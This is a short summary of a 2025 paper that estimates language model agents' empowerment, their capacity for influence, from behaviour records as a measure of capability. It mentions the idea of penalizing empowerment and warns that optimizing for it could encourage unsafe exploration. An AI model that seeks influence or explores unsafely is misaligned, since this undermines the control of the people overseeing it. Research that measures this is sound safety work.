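*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) evaluates what agents can do by estimating their empowerment, a measure of influence that Amodei and colleagues had considered penalizing. The paper estimates it from records of an agent's behaviour, without specifying a goal. The same estimate could in principle be used as a penalty, but the paper proposes it as a measure of capability and warns that optimizing for empowerment could encourage unsafe exploration.
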